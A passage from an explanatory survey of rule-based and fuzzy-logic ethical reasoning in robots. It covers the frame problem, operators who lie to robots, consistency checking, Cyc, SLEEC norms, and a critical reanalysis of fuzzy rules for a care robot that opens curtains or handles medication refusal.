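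Briggs presented this as a thought experiment and reported no trials. It shows how a missing rule defeats the constraint, but not how often real operators would try such tricks.

### Three robots and a bomb

Briggs compared his robot with those in a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, and R1 works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery with it. R1's knowledge base also contains the fact that the bomb is on the wagon, but R1 never infers that the bomb will come out too.

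The designers therefore build R1D1, which derives the side effects of an action before taking it. R1D1 proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The next model, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of things to ignore, when its bomb goes off.

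The soda-can robot fails in the same way as R1. Briggs feared that the obvious repair would turn it into R1D1. He imagined a robotic weapon working through millions of ways its operators might misuse it while an enemy attacked. Military buyers might then prefer robots without any ethical check. He mentioned Arkin's proposal to let an operator override the check after giving credentials, which the robot would record. An override would end the paralysis, but in the soda-can room the operator who could use it is the person trying to destroy the tower.

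Better information would not help R1D1 either, because it would still have to find the part about the bomb in time. Dennett supposed that it had exact probabilities for everything, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon.

Unlike R1D1, an action checker has undesired consequences already marked by its designers, so its engine can chain backwards from "the red tower falls" and ignore the colour of the walls. This makes paralysis less likely, as long as the rules don't describe too many ways for the tower to fall. But the original robot has no rule connecting `go_straight` to the fall, so backward chaining cannot help it.

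### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

Dennett used "frame problem" to mean the whole difficulty of acting on the right knowledge in time. Logicians use the term more narrowly and distinguish the frame problem from the ramification and qualification problems.

The frame problem, which STRIPS partly solved, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with one rule for painting and one for moving. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. In ordinary logic, these rules imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. Designers can add frame axioms, such as "moving an object does not change its colour", but they need one for almost every pair of action and property, so 20 actions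 and 100 properties require nearly 2,000 axioms.

In 1991, Reiter proposed using a single successor-state axiom for each property. For the red tower, it could read:

```
standing(red) after A  if and only if
    A builds red, or
    standing(red) before A and A does not topple red
```

A hundred properties now need only a hundred axioms. Thielscher (1999) pointed out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that this solves the representation problem but not the inference problem. To infer whether the red tower is still standing after 50 actions, the engine may have to apply the axiom 50 times, even if no action affected the tower. Thielscher's alternative, the state update axiom, describes only the difference an action makes to the whole state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is more or less solved.

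However, a successor-state axiom assumes that the designers have listed every way in which a property can change. Briggs's robot originally had only `knock_down` listed as an action that topples a tower. With the axiom above, the robot would wrongly derive that going straight leaves the red tower standing, which is worse than failing to derive that the tower falls.

The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects. Weld and Etzioni avoided it by excluding such effects from their planner's rules to keep planning tractable. General rules about the world are not enough by themselves, as McIlraith (1997) shows in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, with a simplified power plant:

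```
water_flows  if  power_works and pump_works and pump_on
```

In this example, the rule is that water flows if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply work. At first both work, but the pump is off and no water flows. When somebody switches the pump on, the rule remains true if water starts to flow, but also if the power supply fails or the pump breaks at that moment. Each possibility adds one change, so a reasoner that assumes as little change as possible cannot choose between them. McIlraith therefore treats the rule as causal, so switching on the pump can change whether water flows, but not whether the pump or power supply works. Her procedure converts such rules into successor-state axioms, as long as no property depends on itself through a chain of rules. Two towers that could each knock the other over violate that condition.

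The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that might prevent an action from succeeding. The standard example is a potato in the tailpipe that keeps a car from starting. Even a driver who checks the tailpipe can't be sure it stays clear during the walk to the driver's door. Designers therefore have the inference engine assume by default that an action succeeds unless something abnormal interferes, and that there are as few abnormalities as possible.

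*The Qualification Problem*, by Thielscher, shows how this default can go wrong. A robot glues a block to a table and then tries to lift it. We should predict that the gluing works and the block is then abnormally hard to move. But if the glue was unusable from the start, the gluing fails and the robot can lift the block. Each outcome contains one abnormality, so the engine cannot rule out either, or even conclude that the gluing will succeed. Thielscher's method assumes away only abnormalities that have no cause. Gluing causes the block to be stuck, but nothing causes the glue to be unusable, so the engine can predict that the gluing will work. He implemented this method in a programming language and used it to control robots.

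Even when people have supplied all the rules, these solutions don't explain how a machine should decide which facts to reconsider. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position. Many programs leave every other fact unchanged, so if a spoon was in the cup, the knowledge base still lists the spoon as being in the cupboard. Rules about relevance could help, but relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to note that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to note that the shelf is clear. Critics argue that rules for recognising the task would need further rules of the same kind, without end.

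People overlook consequences too, so it is fair to say a robot need not be perfect, but designers still need to know which consequences it can safely overlook. They can partly answer this for a small room with a fixed set of objects and actions. It is much harder for a household robot that encounters new objects every day.

### An operator who lies

Even with a complete set of rules, the robot can reach a false conclusion from a false fact. Briggs imagined a robot that accepts everything its operator says. The operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and that the red tower is really green. The robot updates its knowledge base and knocks the tower down.

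An improved version tests its own sensors and gives their readings priority over what the operator says. The operator now lies that the red tower's owner has given it to him. A colour sensor can't check ownership, so this robot knocks the tower down as well. Errors in translating speech into logic could also give the robot false facts, even if nobody lies.

Briggs then imagined a robot that stops accepting anything its operator says once the operator has given a forbidden order. Lies no longer work on this robot, but it also rejects honest corrections. An operator who mixed up the towers can't explain the mistake, and the robot becomes useless to them.

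He concluded that the robot has to model the operator's beliefs and intentions. To tell a mistake from a deliberate violation, it needs to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the command will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. It could do this by asking. If the operator tells it to go straight, it could warn that this would knock down the red tower, and an honest operator would withdraw the command. But it can give this warning only if it has the effect rule that the original robot lacked.

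A dishonest operator can also lie when answering the robot's questions. Briggs admitted this difficulty and offered no full solution. He pointed to research on doctors whose patients may be lying to obtain painkillers, where the doctor compares hypotheses such as ignorance and ill intent with what the patient says. He also suggested giving each operator a trust value that would determine how much computing time the robot spends looking for manipulation, though he was unsure how to calculate that value.

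The robot could handle the supposed gift more simply by accepting a change of ownership only from the recorded owner, just as a bank does not transfer money on the recipient's word. It would not need to work out what the operator is thinking. The case for modelling beliefs is stronger when an authorised person gives a dangerous order, because checking that person's identity does not reveal whether the order is a mistake.

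### Robots that decline and give a reason

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, went beyond the thought experiment and gave a small humanoid robot, a Nao, a procedure for rejecting orders. They listed five questions that it should answer before accepting one. Does it have the necessary instructions? Is it physically able? Do its other goals leave time? Does its role oblige it to obey this person? Would the action violate a norm? Their safety rules worked roughly like this:

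```
adopt(G)        if  obliged(G) and not may_decline(G)
may_decline(G)  if  unsafe(G)
unsafe(G)       if  may_harm_someone(G)
may_harm_someone(walk_forward)
                if  no_support_ahead and not exception
```

`G` is the goal in the order, and "someone" includes the robot. In the demonstration, the Nao stood facing the edge of a surface when a person told it to walk forward. It answered, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

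The safety rules did not stop the robot the first time. The knowledge base did not yet contain `no_support_ahead`, so the engine could not derive any danger, and the robot adopted the goal. It would have walked off the edge if the walking routine had not switched on the sonar sensors, detected the edge and stopped. The routine then stored the missing fact, so the second refusal came from the safety rules.

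IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* noted that this robot reverses Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because it puts its own safety above obedience. Yet a single promise to catch the robot was enough to make it obey, because the rule allowed for that exception. Briggs and Scheutz described no check of whether the person was truthful or close enough to catch it.

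When a robot explains why it refused an order, an honest user can correct a mistaken fact, but a dishonest user learns which fact to lie about. Briggs and Scheutz called their demonstrations proofs of concept that needed more systematic testing. In one planned experiment, people would order a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans.

### Contradictory and circular rules

The robot can detect some false statements without modelling anybody's mind, because they contradict its knowledge base. If the sensor reports a red tower, the operator says it is green, and a rule states that every tower has one colour, at least one of the three must be wrong. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2018) presents a fast way to find such conflicts in a robot's facts, rules and planned actions.

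In their example, a household robot detects something rolling across a table. It may be a glass that is about to fall, or only a moving patch of light. Slightly simplified, the robot has these rules:

```
rolling and not stop     →  falls
rolling and stop         →  not falls
falls                    →  breaks
not falls                →  not breaks
breaks                   →  useless
not breaks               →  not useless
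useless                  →  wrong_action
stop                     →  handles
handles and only_light   →  wrong_sensing
```

The robot's goals are to keep the object usable, act correctly and interpret its sensors correctly. It can easily choose an action if only one of `rolling` and `only_light` is true. But if its sensors report both, neither doing nothing nor reaching out fits all the statements. Doing nothing is wrong because the object falls and breaks. Reaching out means handling a patch of light, which contradicts the goal of correct sensing. The robot therefore needs readings from other sensors to rule out one of the two reports.

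Rules can also chase each other in circles. Qu and Veres add two that seem reasonable on their own:

```
useless      →  stop
not useless  →  not stop
```

Suppose the object really is a glass. If the robot plans to stop it, the glass won't fall or break, so it won't be useless, and the last rule cancels the plan. Without the plan, the glass will fall, break and become useless, so the robot plans to stop it again. The robot repeats this cycle without settling on a plan, and meanwhile the glass reaches the edge.

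Qu and Veres's method gives each statement the value true, false or unknown, and simultaneously applies all rules whose conditions hold. It finds contradictions by looking for pairs of rules that assign opposite values to the same statement, then checking whether the robot's reasoning can ever reach a point where both apply. It finds circular reasoning by identifying every combination of values that the rules leave unchanged, then working backwards to check whether every possible starting point leads to one of them. When the check fails, the program can produce a shortest sequence of steps to the contradiction or loop, so a programmer can see which rules to change.

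The largest test had 352 variables and about 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ reachable combinations. Checking for contradictions took less than a thousandth of a second. Checking for loops took 0.022 seconds, compared with 73 seconds for a standard method. The program can handle so many combinations because it stores them in compressed form. But the test rules were copies of one simple chain, and a real robot's less regular rules may not compress as well.

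The check is useful for debugging and could run on the robot itself, but it wouldn't save the red tower, because the original soda-can robot has too few rules for them to contradict each other. The lie about the gift also passes the check, because it is consistent with everything the robot's sensors report.

### What an inference engine cannot decide

Qu and Veres chose to use only propositional logic, which treats every statement as a single unit that is either true or false. This logic is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine correctly, in a finite number of steps, whether a conclusion follows. In the worst case, the procedure tries all 2ⁿ combinations of truth values for *n* statements, which can take far too long.

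First-order logic can also express "for every tower" and "there is a tower", and can describe relations between objects. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether a given conclusion follows. If an injury follows from the knowledge base, a complete proof search will eventually find the proof. If it doesn't follow, the search may run forever, and the robot can't tell whether a longer search would find one. The engine could also search in parallel for a proof that nobody will be injured, but that search may never finish either, because the knowledge base may imply neither conclusion.

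A similar limit applies to a checker that judges arbitrary programs. Suppose a software assistant wants to run a script, and the checker has to decide whether the script will ever delete `paper.tex`. The script could run a harmless program and then delete the file, so that the file is deleted only if the program finishes. A checker that always answered correctly would therefore have to decide whether any such program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. In 1953, Henry Rice published a proof that the same holds for every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack.

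These theorems rule out a checker that always finishes and answers correctly for every possible program. A checker can still block any script it can't prove harmless within a second, although it will also block some harmless scripts. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could examine all their states, but there are far too many to examine in practice.

Designers can also restrict the rule language so that forward chaining always stops. If definite clauses may contain variables but no functions that build new objects, a finite knowledge base has only finitely many possible conclusions. With 100 objects, for example, a relation such as `leans_on` can hold between at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs. This guarantee fails if the rules can build endless descriptions, such as the situation after one push, after two pushes, and so on. Limiting the prediction to a fixed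 number of actions restores the guarantee, but the check then misses any harm that occurs later.

Briggs's robot faced an easily decidable question, so undecidability did not cause its failure. The engine could correctly infer that no toppling followed from its rules.

### Cyc and the missing common sense

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc to supply such missing rules on a large scale. It is the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand in a form that an inference engine can use. Cyc was meant to contain what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it, such as that unsupported objects fall. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. According to Cycorp, the company that took over the project, the knowledge base has since grown to tens of millions of assertions. Many of these are simple facts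 rather than rules, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the task was much larger than Lenat expected.

At this size, contradictions are hard to avoid, so Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts called microtheories. Vampires can exist in a microtheory about fiction but not in one about biology. The engine also has fewer rules to search if it uses the right microtheories for the question. Choosing them is another form of the relevance problem. Cyc's language is at least as expressive as first-order logic, so no engine can decide every question in it. Specialised modules answer common types of question quickly, but a general search still needs a time limit.

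A well-known failure from Cyc's earlier years involved a story about Fred, a man shaving with an electric razor. Cyc's rules stated that people have no electrical parts. Its representation of Fred while shaving included the razor, so Cyc generated a query about whether he was still a person. Such an error could be dangerous in a safety check, because a rule against injuring people would no longer apply to Fred while he shaved.

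Cyc could plausibly have supplied the rule that the soda-can robot lacked, since it was built to hold everyday knowledge, such as that a vehicle can knock over a light object. The robot would still have needed a sensor to detect a tower hidden behind another, and a reliable record of who owned that tower. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains and can do. Without one, a designer who connects a robot to Cyc can't tell which harms the robot would still miss.

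## A care robot asked to open the curtains: fuzzy logic at work

The soda-can robot failed because nobody had given it the right rule. A robot can also have the right rule and be unable to apply it, because the rule contains a vague condition such as "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use fuzzy logic to turn that phrase into something a care robot can calculate. In their example, the user asks the robot to open the curtains, and it follows this rule:

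```
if the user is dressed:                        open the curtains
otherwise, if the user is not
highly distressed:                             keep them closed
otherwise:                                     open the curtains
```

The rule is meant to avoid two consequences. Open curtains may expose an undressed person to people outside, and a refusal may upset the person who asked. People predicted both consequences when they wrote the rule, so the robot only has to work out which line applies. Assadi and Inverardi present the example as an illustration and report no trial with users.

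### How people arrived at the rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, developed the rule for a robot that helps people get dressed at home. They call it a SLEEC rule, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. People, including users, carers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers, carry out all five stages of their method.

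The group starts by collecting principles from laws, professional codes, religious texts, moral philosophy and conversations with the community. For the dressing robot, these include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. The group then connects each principle to something the robot can do. This robot can understand speech and control the curtains, so one way it can respect the user's autonomy is to follow instructions. This leads to a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

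Next, the group looks for problems the rule might cause. Opening the curtains could expose somebody who is undressed, so privacy conflicts with autonomy. Townsend and colleagues define a conflict as a case where the machine ought to do two things but cannot do both. Here they give privacy priority by adding an exception. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

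The last stage repeats the search on the new rule. A refusal might make the user highly distressed, so Assadi and Inverardi add another exception, under which the robot opens the curtains after all. This favours autonomy and psychological health over privacy. They keep both exceptions but drop the explanation, although an explanation might prevent some of the distress.

Townsend and colleagues leave it to the people involved to decide which principle matters most in each setting, rather than ranking the principles in general. Some disagreements among those people may remain. Townsend and colleagues also do not expect the list of exceptions ever to be complete, and they mention one more, for a dark room at night, where nobody outside could see in. They describe the method as a proof of concept that leaves out many practical difficulties.

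### Checking the rules against each other

Before a program can check such a rule, somebody has to settle what "unless" means. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It implies that she attends if she is not in Rome, but leaves open what happens if she is, since she might join remotely. They therefore translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". The words "in which case" then introduce what should happen if B is true. For the curtains, this gives three formulas:

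```
asked and dressed                                   →  must_open
asked and not dressed and not highly_distressed     →  must_not_open and must_explain
asked and not dressed and highly_distressed         →  must_open
```

If the sensors detect that a dressed user has asked for the curtains to be opened, an ordinary inference engine derives `must_open`. Assadi and Inverardi prefer the if-otherwise form because they think "unless" causes logical problems when a rule has several exceptions. The robot opens and closes the curtains in the same cases with either form.

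Exactly one line of the rule applies to each request, so the rule cannot contradict itself, but it can contradict other rules. Townsend and colleagues also list a rule requiring the robot to close the curtains while dressing the user, except on the third floor or above. If a highly distressed user on the ground floor asks for the curtains to be opened while being dressed, the first rule requires the robot to open them and the dressing rule requires it to keep them closed.

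*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for such conflicts. People write the rules in a restricted form of English that can include time limits. For example, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. The tool translates the rules into an extended first-order logic and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a situation in which all the formulas are true. If another rule forbids opening the curtains within 40 minutes of any request, the solver finds no sequence of events in which a dressed user makes a request and the robot obeys both rules.

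Other conflicts depend on timing. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and another forbids it to open them for 30 minutes after a certain request. If the request comes 10 minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban covers all 30 remaining minutes, so the robot can't follow both rules. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the robot can still open the curtains in the last 5 minutes. Someone reading the rules one at a time could easily miss this conflict.

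The tool also tests whether the rules prevent something the robot is meant to do. In one example, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although the designers wanted it to stay for at least 30. Another test checks whether the robot could obey every rule and still do something that people have listed as undesirable.

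Feng and colleagues tried the tool on 233 rules from nine projects, and each analysis took less than a minute. It found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules and 38 gaps. The rules for a dressing robot, which included 39 exceptions, contained one conflict and one gap. The tool also reported three other gaps in these rules, which the rule writers dismissed. All the teams had already reviewed their rules by hand, so the tool found problems they had missed. But the rule writers were also co-authors of the study, though they did not develop the tool, and the study had no control group.

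*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a later description of the tool of the same name, explains how the program turns the solver's proof into a readable diagnosis. In *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (2023), Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues also verify the machine itself against its rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a way to enforce the rules while the machine is running.

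A solver can establish that the robot opens the curtains whenever the user is highly distressed, but it takes the distress as given and cannot determine whether a heart rate of 156 counts as high distress. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic to assess that.

### Is the user dressed?

The user first scores each type of clothing by how far it makes her feel dressed:

| Clothing | Score |
|---|---|
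| Dresses | 1 |
| Nightgowns and robes | 0.8 |
| Trousers, skirts and other bottoms | 0.5 |
| Shirts, blouses and other tops | 0.4 |
| Socks, hats, belts and ties | 0.1 |
| Jewellery, watches and sunglasses | 0 |

She also sets a threshold of 0.8. The robot takes the highest score within each type of clothing and adds up the results. A T-shirt and a sweatshirt worn over it therefore together count as 0.4. With trousers, the total is 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. Trousers and a hat come to only 0.6. A robe alone scores 0.8, which is just enough.

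Assadi and Inverardi call these scores possibilities rather than probabilities, a distinction that is part of a wider dispute about fuzzy logic. In winter, the user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress makes her fully dressed. In possibility theory, the score for several alternatives together is the highest of their separate scores. Used alone, this rule would give a shirt and trousers a score of 0.5, so nobody wearing them would count as dressed. The robot gets the sensible answer only because the formula then adds the scores for different types of clothing.

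The published algorithm does not match this formula. It picks the highest-scoring garment and adds its score, but does not remove the garment from the list before the next round. With a shirt and trousers, it runs two rounds. It counts the trousers in the first, then picks them again in the second, discards them as a repeat, and stops before reaching the shirt. The total stays at 0.5, so the robot would refuse to open the curtains for a calm, fully clothed user. Removing each garment after counting it would fix this. However, the algorithm would still recognise repeats by their score rather than by the type of clothing, so if the user gave tops and bottoms 0.4 each, it would count only one.

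This step returns 1 if the user is dressed and 0 if not. If the result is 1, the robot opens the curtains. Otherwise it calculates the user's distress.

### How distressed is the user?

The robot uses four inputs: age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Fuzzification turns age into degrees of "young", "middle-aged" and "old", and each of the other inputs into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high". For age, Assadi and Inverardi use curves that Zadeh proposed in the 1970s, including these two:

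```
young(age)        =  1 / (1 + ((age − 25) / 5)²)     above 25
middle_aged(age)  =  1 / (1 + ((age − 45) / 4)⁴)     from 35 up to 45
```

A 40-year-old is young to degree 0.10 and middle-aged to degree 0.29. The degree of "old" is 0 until age 50, so none of the three labels fits a 40-year-old well.

The other inputs have trapezoidal curves. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 beats per minute is fully medium, and a rate above 180 is fully high. Between 153 and 180, "medium" falls as "high" rises. If both change linearly, a rate of 156 is high to degree (156 − 153) / (180 − 153) = 0.11 and medium to degree 0.89.

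Fuzzy rules then connect the four inputs to low, medium or high distress, which have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Assadi and Inverardi print only one rule in full, which assigns high distress if the user is old and all three measurements are high. They also omit the curves for blood pressure and temperature, and the arithmetic behind their result.

A worked example therefore needs some assumptions. Take an undressed 40-year-old with a heart rate of 156, whose blood pressure and temperature are fully medium. Assume that the rule table gives medium distress if the heart rate is medium too, and high distress if it is high. Four rules then apply. The weight of each rule is the smallest of its four input degrees, following Zadeh's operator for "and". Blood pressure and temperature both have degree 1, so they never determine the minimum here:

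| Age label | Heart-rate label | Age degree | Heart-rate degree | Weight | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged | Medium | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Middle-aged | High | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Young | Medium | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Young | High | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.8 |

For defuzzification, the robot multiplies each distress value by its weight, adds up the products, and divides by the total weight:

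```
(0.29 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.8) / 0.60  =  0.605
```

Assadi and Inverardi set the cut-off at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. At 155 beats per minute, the same calculation gives about 0.58, so the robot leaves them closed.

The user's age affects this result in a way that probably nobody intended. If 40 fitted one age label fully, the weights at 156 beats would be 0.89 for medium distress and 0.11 for high. The score would be 0.53, and the curtains would stay closed until the heart rate reached 163. But 40 falls between two labels and fits neither well, which caps the weight of every rule at 0.29 or 0.10. The cap greatly reduces the weight for medium distress but barely changes the weight for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains at a heart rate seven beats lower. Multiplying the degrees instead of taking the minimum removes this effect. The score is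 then 0.53 again, and the curtains stay closed.

### A score of 0.635

In Assadi and Inverardi's own example, the distress score is 0.635. They place it between medium and high distress, and treat it as high. If only the rules for medium and high distress contribute, their shares of the total weight must be 0.55 and 0.45:

```
0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8  =  0.635     open the curtains
0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.8  =  0.590     keep them closed
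```

The score of 0.635 is closer to medium than to high, but it exceeds 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains. In the second line, the user is slightly calmer and the curtains stay closed. With these two levels, the score exceeds 0.6 when the rules for high distress have more than a third of the weight.

Assadi and Inverardi justify the cut-off by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6. But in their formula, the rules for high distress outweigh those for medium distress only above 0.65. A cut-off of 0.65 would have kept the curtains closed in their example.

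Other mixtures also produce 0.635, including one in which high distress has the largest share (0.05 low, 0.45 medium and 0.50 high), so a reader can't work out the mixture from the final number alone. A score of 0.5 can mean that every applicable rule indicates medium distress, or that half the weight indicates low distress and half high. A nurse would probably want to know which, because readings that disagree so strongly may point to a faulty sensor.

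The graded calculation ends in a sharp cut-off, which fuzzy sets were meant to avoid. Assadi and Inverardi list a separate membership function for "highly" but never define it, and the final algorithm uses the 0.6 cut-off instead. The user chooses the clothing scores and the dressing threshold, but someone else has to choose the curves, the three distress levels and the cut-off that determines when other concerns outweigh her privacy.

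The rule fixes the balance between competing ethical considerations in advance, and the distress score only determines whether the exception applies, although Assadi and Inverardi say that their method balances these considerations dynamically. Once the user counts as undressed, how exposed she is makes no difference. The robot requires the same distress score to open the curtains for somebody in trousers, with a clothing score of 0.5, as for somebody wearing nothing. The calculation also doesn't include whether anybody is outside the window.

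### Eighty-one rules for four inputs

Four inputs with three labels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so a complete table needs 81 rules. Assadi and Inverardi give the number as 3⁵ = 243, but this also counts the three possible outputs for each combination. A rule table assigns only one output to each combination, and their own algorithm goes through 81 combinations.

The table grows quickly as inputs are added. Townsend and colleagues' robot was also supposed to recognise distress from speech and facial expressions. Adding both inputs would require 3⁶ = 729 rules, or 15,625 with five labels per input instead of three. Computing them is easy, but somebody has to decide what each combination means. Designers can write broader rules that ignore some inputs, but then they have to check what happens where these rules overlap.

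Leaving out speech and facial expressions keeps the table small, but they may be the best signs of the distress that the rule is about. A raised heart rate and temperature might instead mean an infection, which opening the curtains would not help. The exception exists because a refusal can upset the user, but the robot cannot detect that distress by measuring before it refuses. It would have to measure again afterwards.

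The heart-rate ranges are also doubtful. Assadi and Inverardi credit them to Harvard Health Publishing. Their limits of 90 and 153 are exactly 50 and 85 per cent of 180, which is 220 minus the user's age. This matches a common rule of thumb for target heart rates during exercise, so the ranges may be reasonable for a person on a treadmill, but they are a poor choice for a nursing home. A resting adult's heart rate is usually between 60 and 100, so 140 beats per minute would be alarming in somebody sitting in a chair, yet the robot would classify it as fully medium.

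### What the degrees add

The main advantage of a gradual scale is that the robot does not ignore a reading just because it falls short of a limit. Suppose that blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are each medium to degree 0.55 and high to degree 0.45. A program that rounds each one to the nearest label records three medium readings and no sign of high distress. Suppose also that the fuzzy table gives high distress when at least two measurements are high and medium distress otherwise, and that the user's age fits one label fully. The rules for medium distress then have a total weight of 1.9 and those for high distress 1.8, which gives a score of about 0.65. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot responds to three borderline readings that the rounding program would have missed. A small change in any reading changes the score only slightly, though the decision still flips at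 0.6.

People can also inspect the choices built into the method. A user can object that a robe should not count as dressed, and a nurse can reject the heart-rate ranges. They could not do this so easily with a neural network trained to recognise distress. But reasonable-looking parts can combine badly, as with the smart home that failed to switch on the lights in a fire and the effect of age here. Inspecting each curve separately would not reveal that effect. Designers could instead run the calculation for many ages and heart rates, and ask carers to review the points where the decision changes.

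These advantages would matter more if the robot had more than two responses. With Zadeh's two thresholds, set for example at 0.5 and 0.7, it could ask the user whenever the score falls between them. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, propose resolving conflicts through such exchanges. A robot that says "You are undressed. Should I still open them?" may learn more from the answer than from a heart rate. The measurements would still be useful when the user cannot answer, perhaps because of panic or severe dementia.

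Sometimes the robot could avoid the conflict. Weld and Etzioni's planner made a backup before a dangerous deletion, which removed the condition that made the deletion harmful. In this case, the harmful condition is that the user is undressed, and the rule was written for a robot that helps people dress. It could offer her a robe, which has a score of 0.8, and then open the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi's algorithm cannot find this solution, however accurately it measures distress, because it chooses only between opening the curtains and keeping them closed.

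## A patient who refuses medicine: fuzzy rules for risk

The curtain robot used fuzzy logic only to judge whether its user was highly distressed. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy rules for a whole decision, from the patient's condition to the robot's response. In its example, a care robot brings a competent adult her medicine and she refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. Her health may suffer if the robot accepts, but insisting would pressure someone who is entitled to refuse.

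The case comes from MedEthEx, an earlier program that gave each ethical duty a weight and chose the action with the highest weighted total. In *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, published a year before their 2025 paper, Dyoub and Lisi objected that the basis for such weights was unclear. They proposed that the robot first estimate the risk of harm and then choose an action to reduce it.

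### Six rules and one patient

The robot starts with two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the illness and one for the patient's mental condition. In the 2024 version, a doctor supplies the severity after regular check-ups, and the robot judges the mental condition from conversation, movement and facial expressions. Fuzzification turns each rating into degrees of three labels. Three rules then derive the risk of physical harm:

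| Severity | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

Three more rules link the risk to an action:

```
low risk     →  accept the refusal    0.80
medium risk  →  try again later       0.70
high risk    →  try again now         0.90
```

The number after each rule is its certainty factor, the experts' confidence in the rule. The rules that derive low, medium and high risk have the same three factors, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90. The program calculates the degree to which a conclusion holds by combining the degrees of the rule's conditions with Zadeh's operators (the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or") and multiplying the result by the certainty factor.

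Suppose that a patient's illness is medium to degree 0.6 and high to degree 0.4, and that her mental condition is fully average:

```
medium risk       min(0.6, 1) × 0.70  =  0.42
high risk         min(0.4, 1) × 0.90  =  0.36
try again later   0.42 × 0.70         =  0.294
try again now     0.36 × 0.90         =  0.324
```

Medium risk has the higher degree, but "try again now" gets a higher degree than "try again later". If the robot takes the action with the highest degree, it will press her at once, only because the experts have more confidence in the rules about high risk. Certainty factors determine what the robot does here, although they are not meant to express how bad an outcome would be or how much pressure a patient should have to put up with.

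Dyoub and Lisi had programmed the risk calculation but were still working on the rest of the system. The calculation's last step, defuzzification, turns the fuzzy result into a percentage. In their 2024 example, a severity of 3.5 and a mental rating of 2, where 10 is the worst, gave a risk of 35 per cent, between low and medium.

### Drawing the rules as a net

Dyoub and Lisi look for errors in the rules by turning them into a Petri net, a diagram of circles and bars connected by arrows. Each circle, called a place, represents a statement such as "the risk is high". Each bar, called a transition, represents a rule. A token in a place means the statement holds. When all the places leading into a transition have tokens, the transition can fire and put a token in the place it leads to. In a fuzzy Petri net, each token also carries a degree and each transition carries a certainty factor.

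A rule with several alternatives must first be split into separate rules. The six rules become twelve, one for each of the nine cells in the table and one for each of the three actions. The net also has twelve places, because severity, mental condition, risk and action each have three possible values.

A program can then draw a reachability graph, which shows every combination of filled places that the net can reach from a given start. Each arrow in the graph represents one rule firing. If the start is low severity and a good mental condition, one arrow leads to low risk and another to accepting the refusal. The graph can expose missing and redundant rules, as well as the contradictions and loops that Qu and Veres's method also finds:

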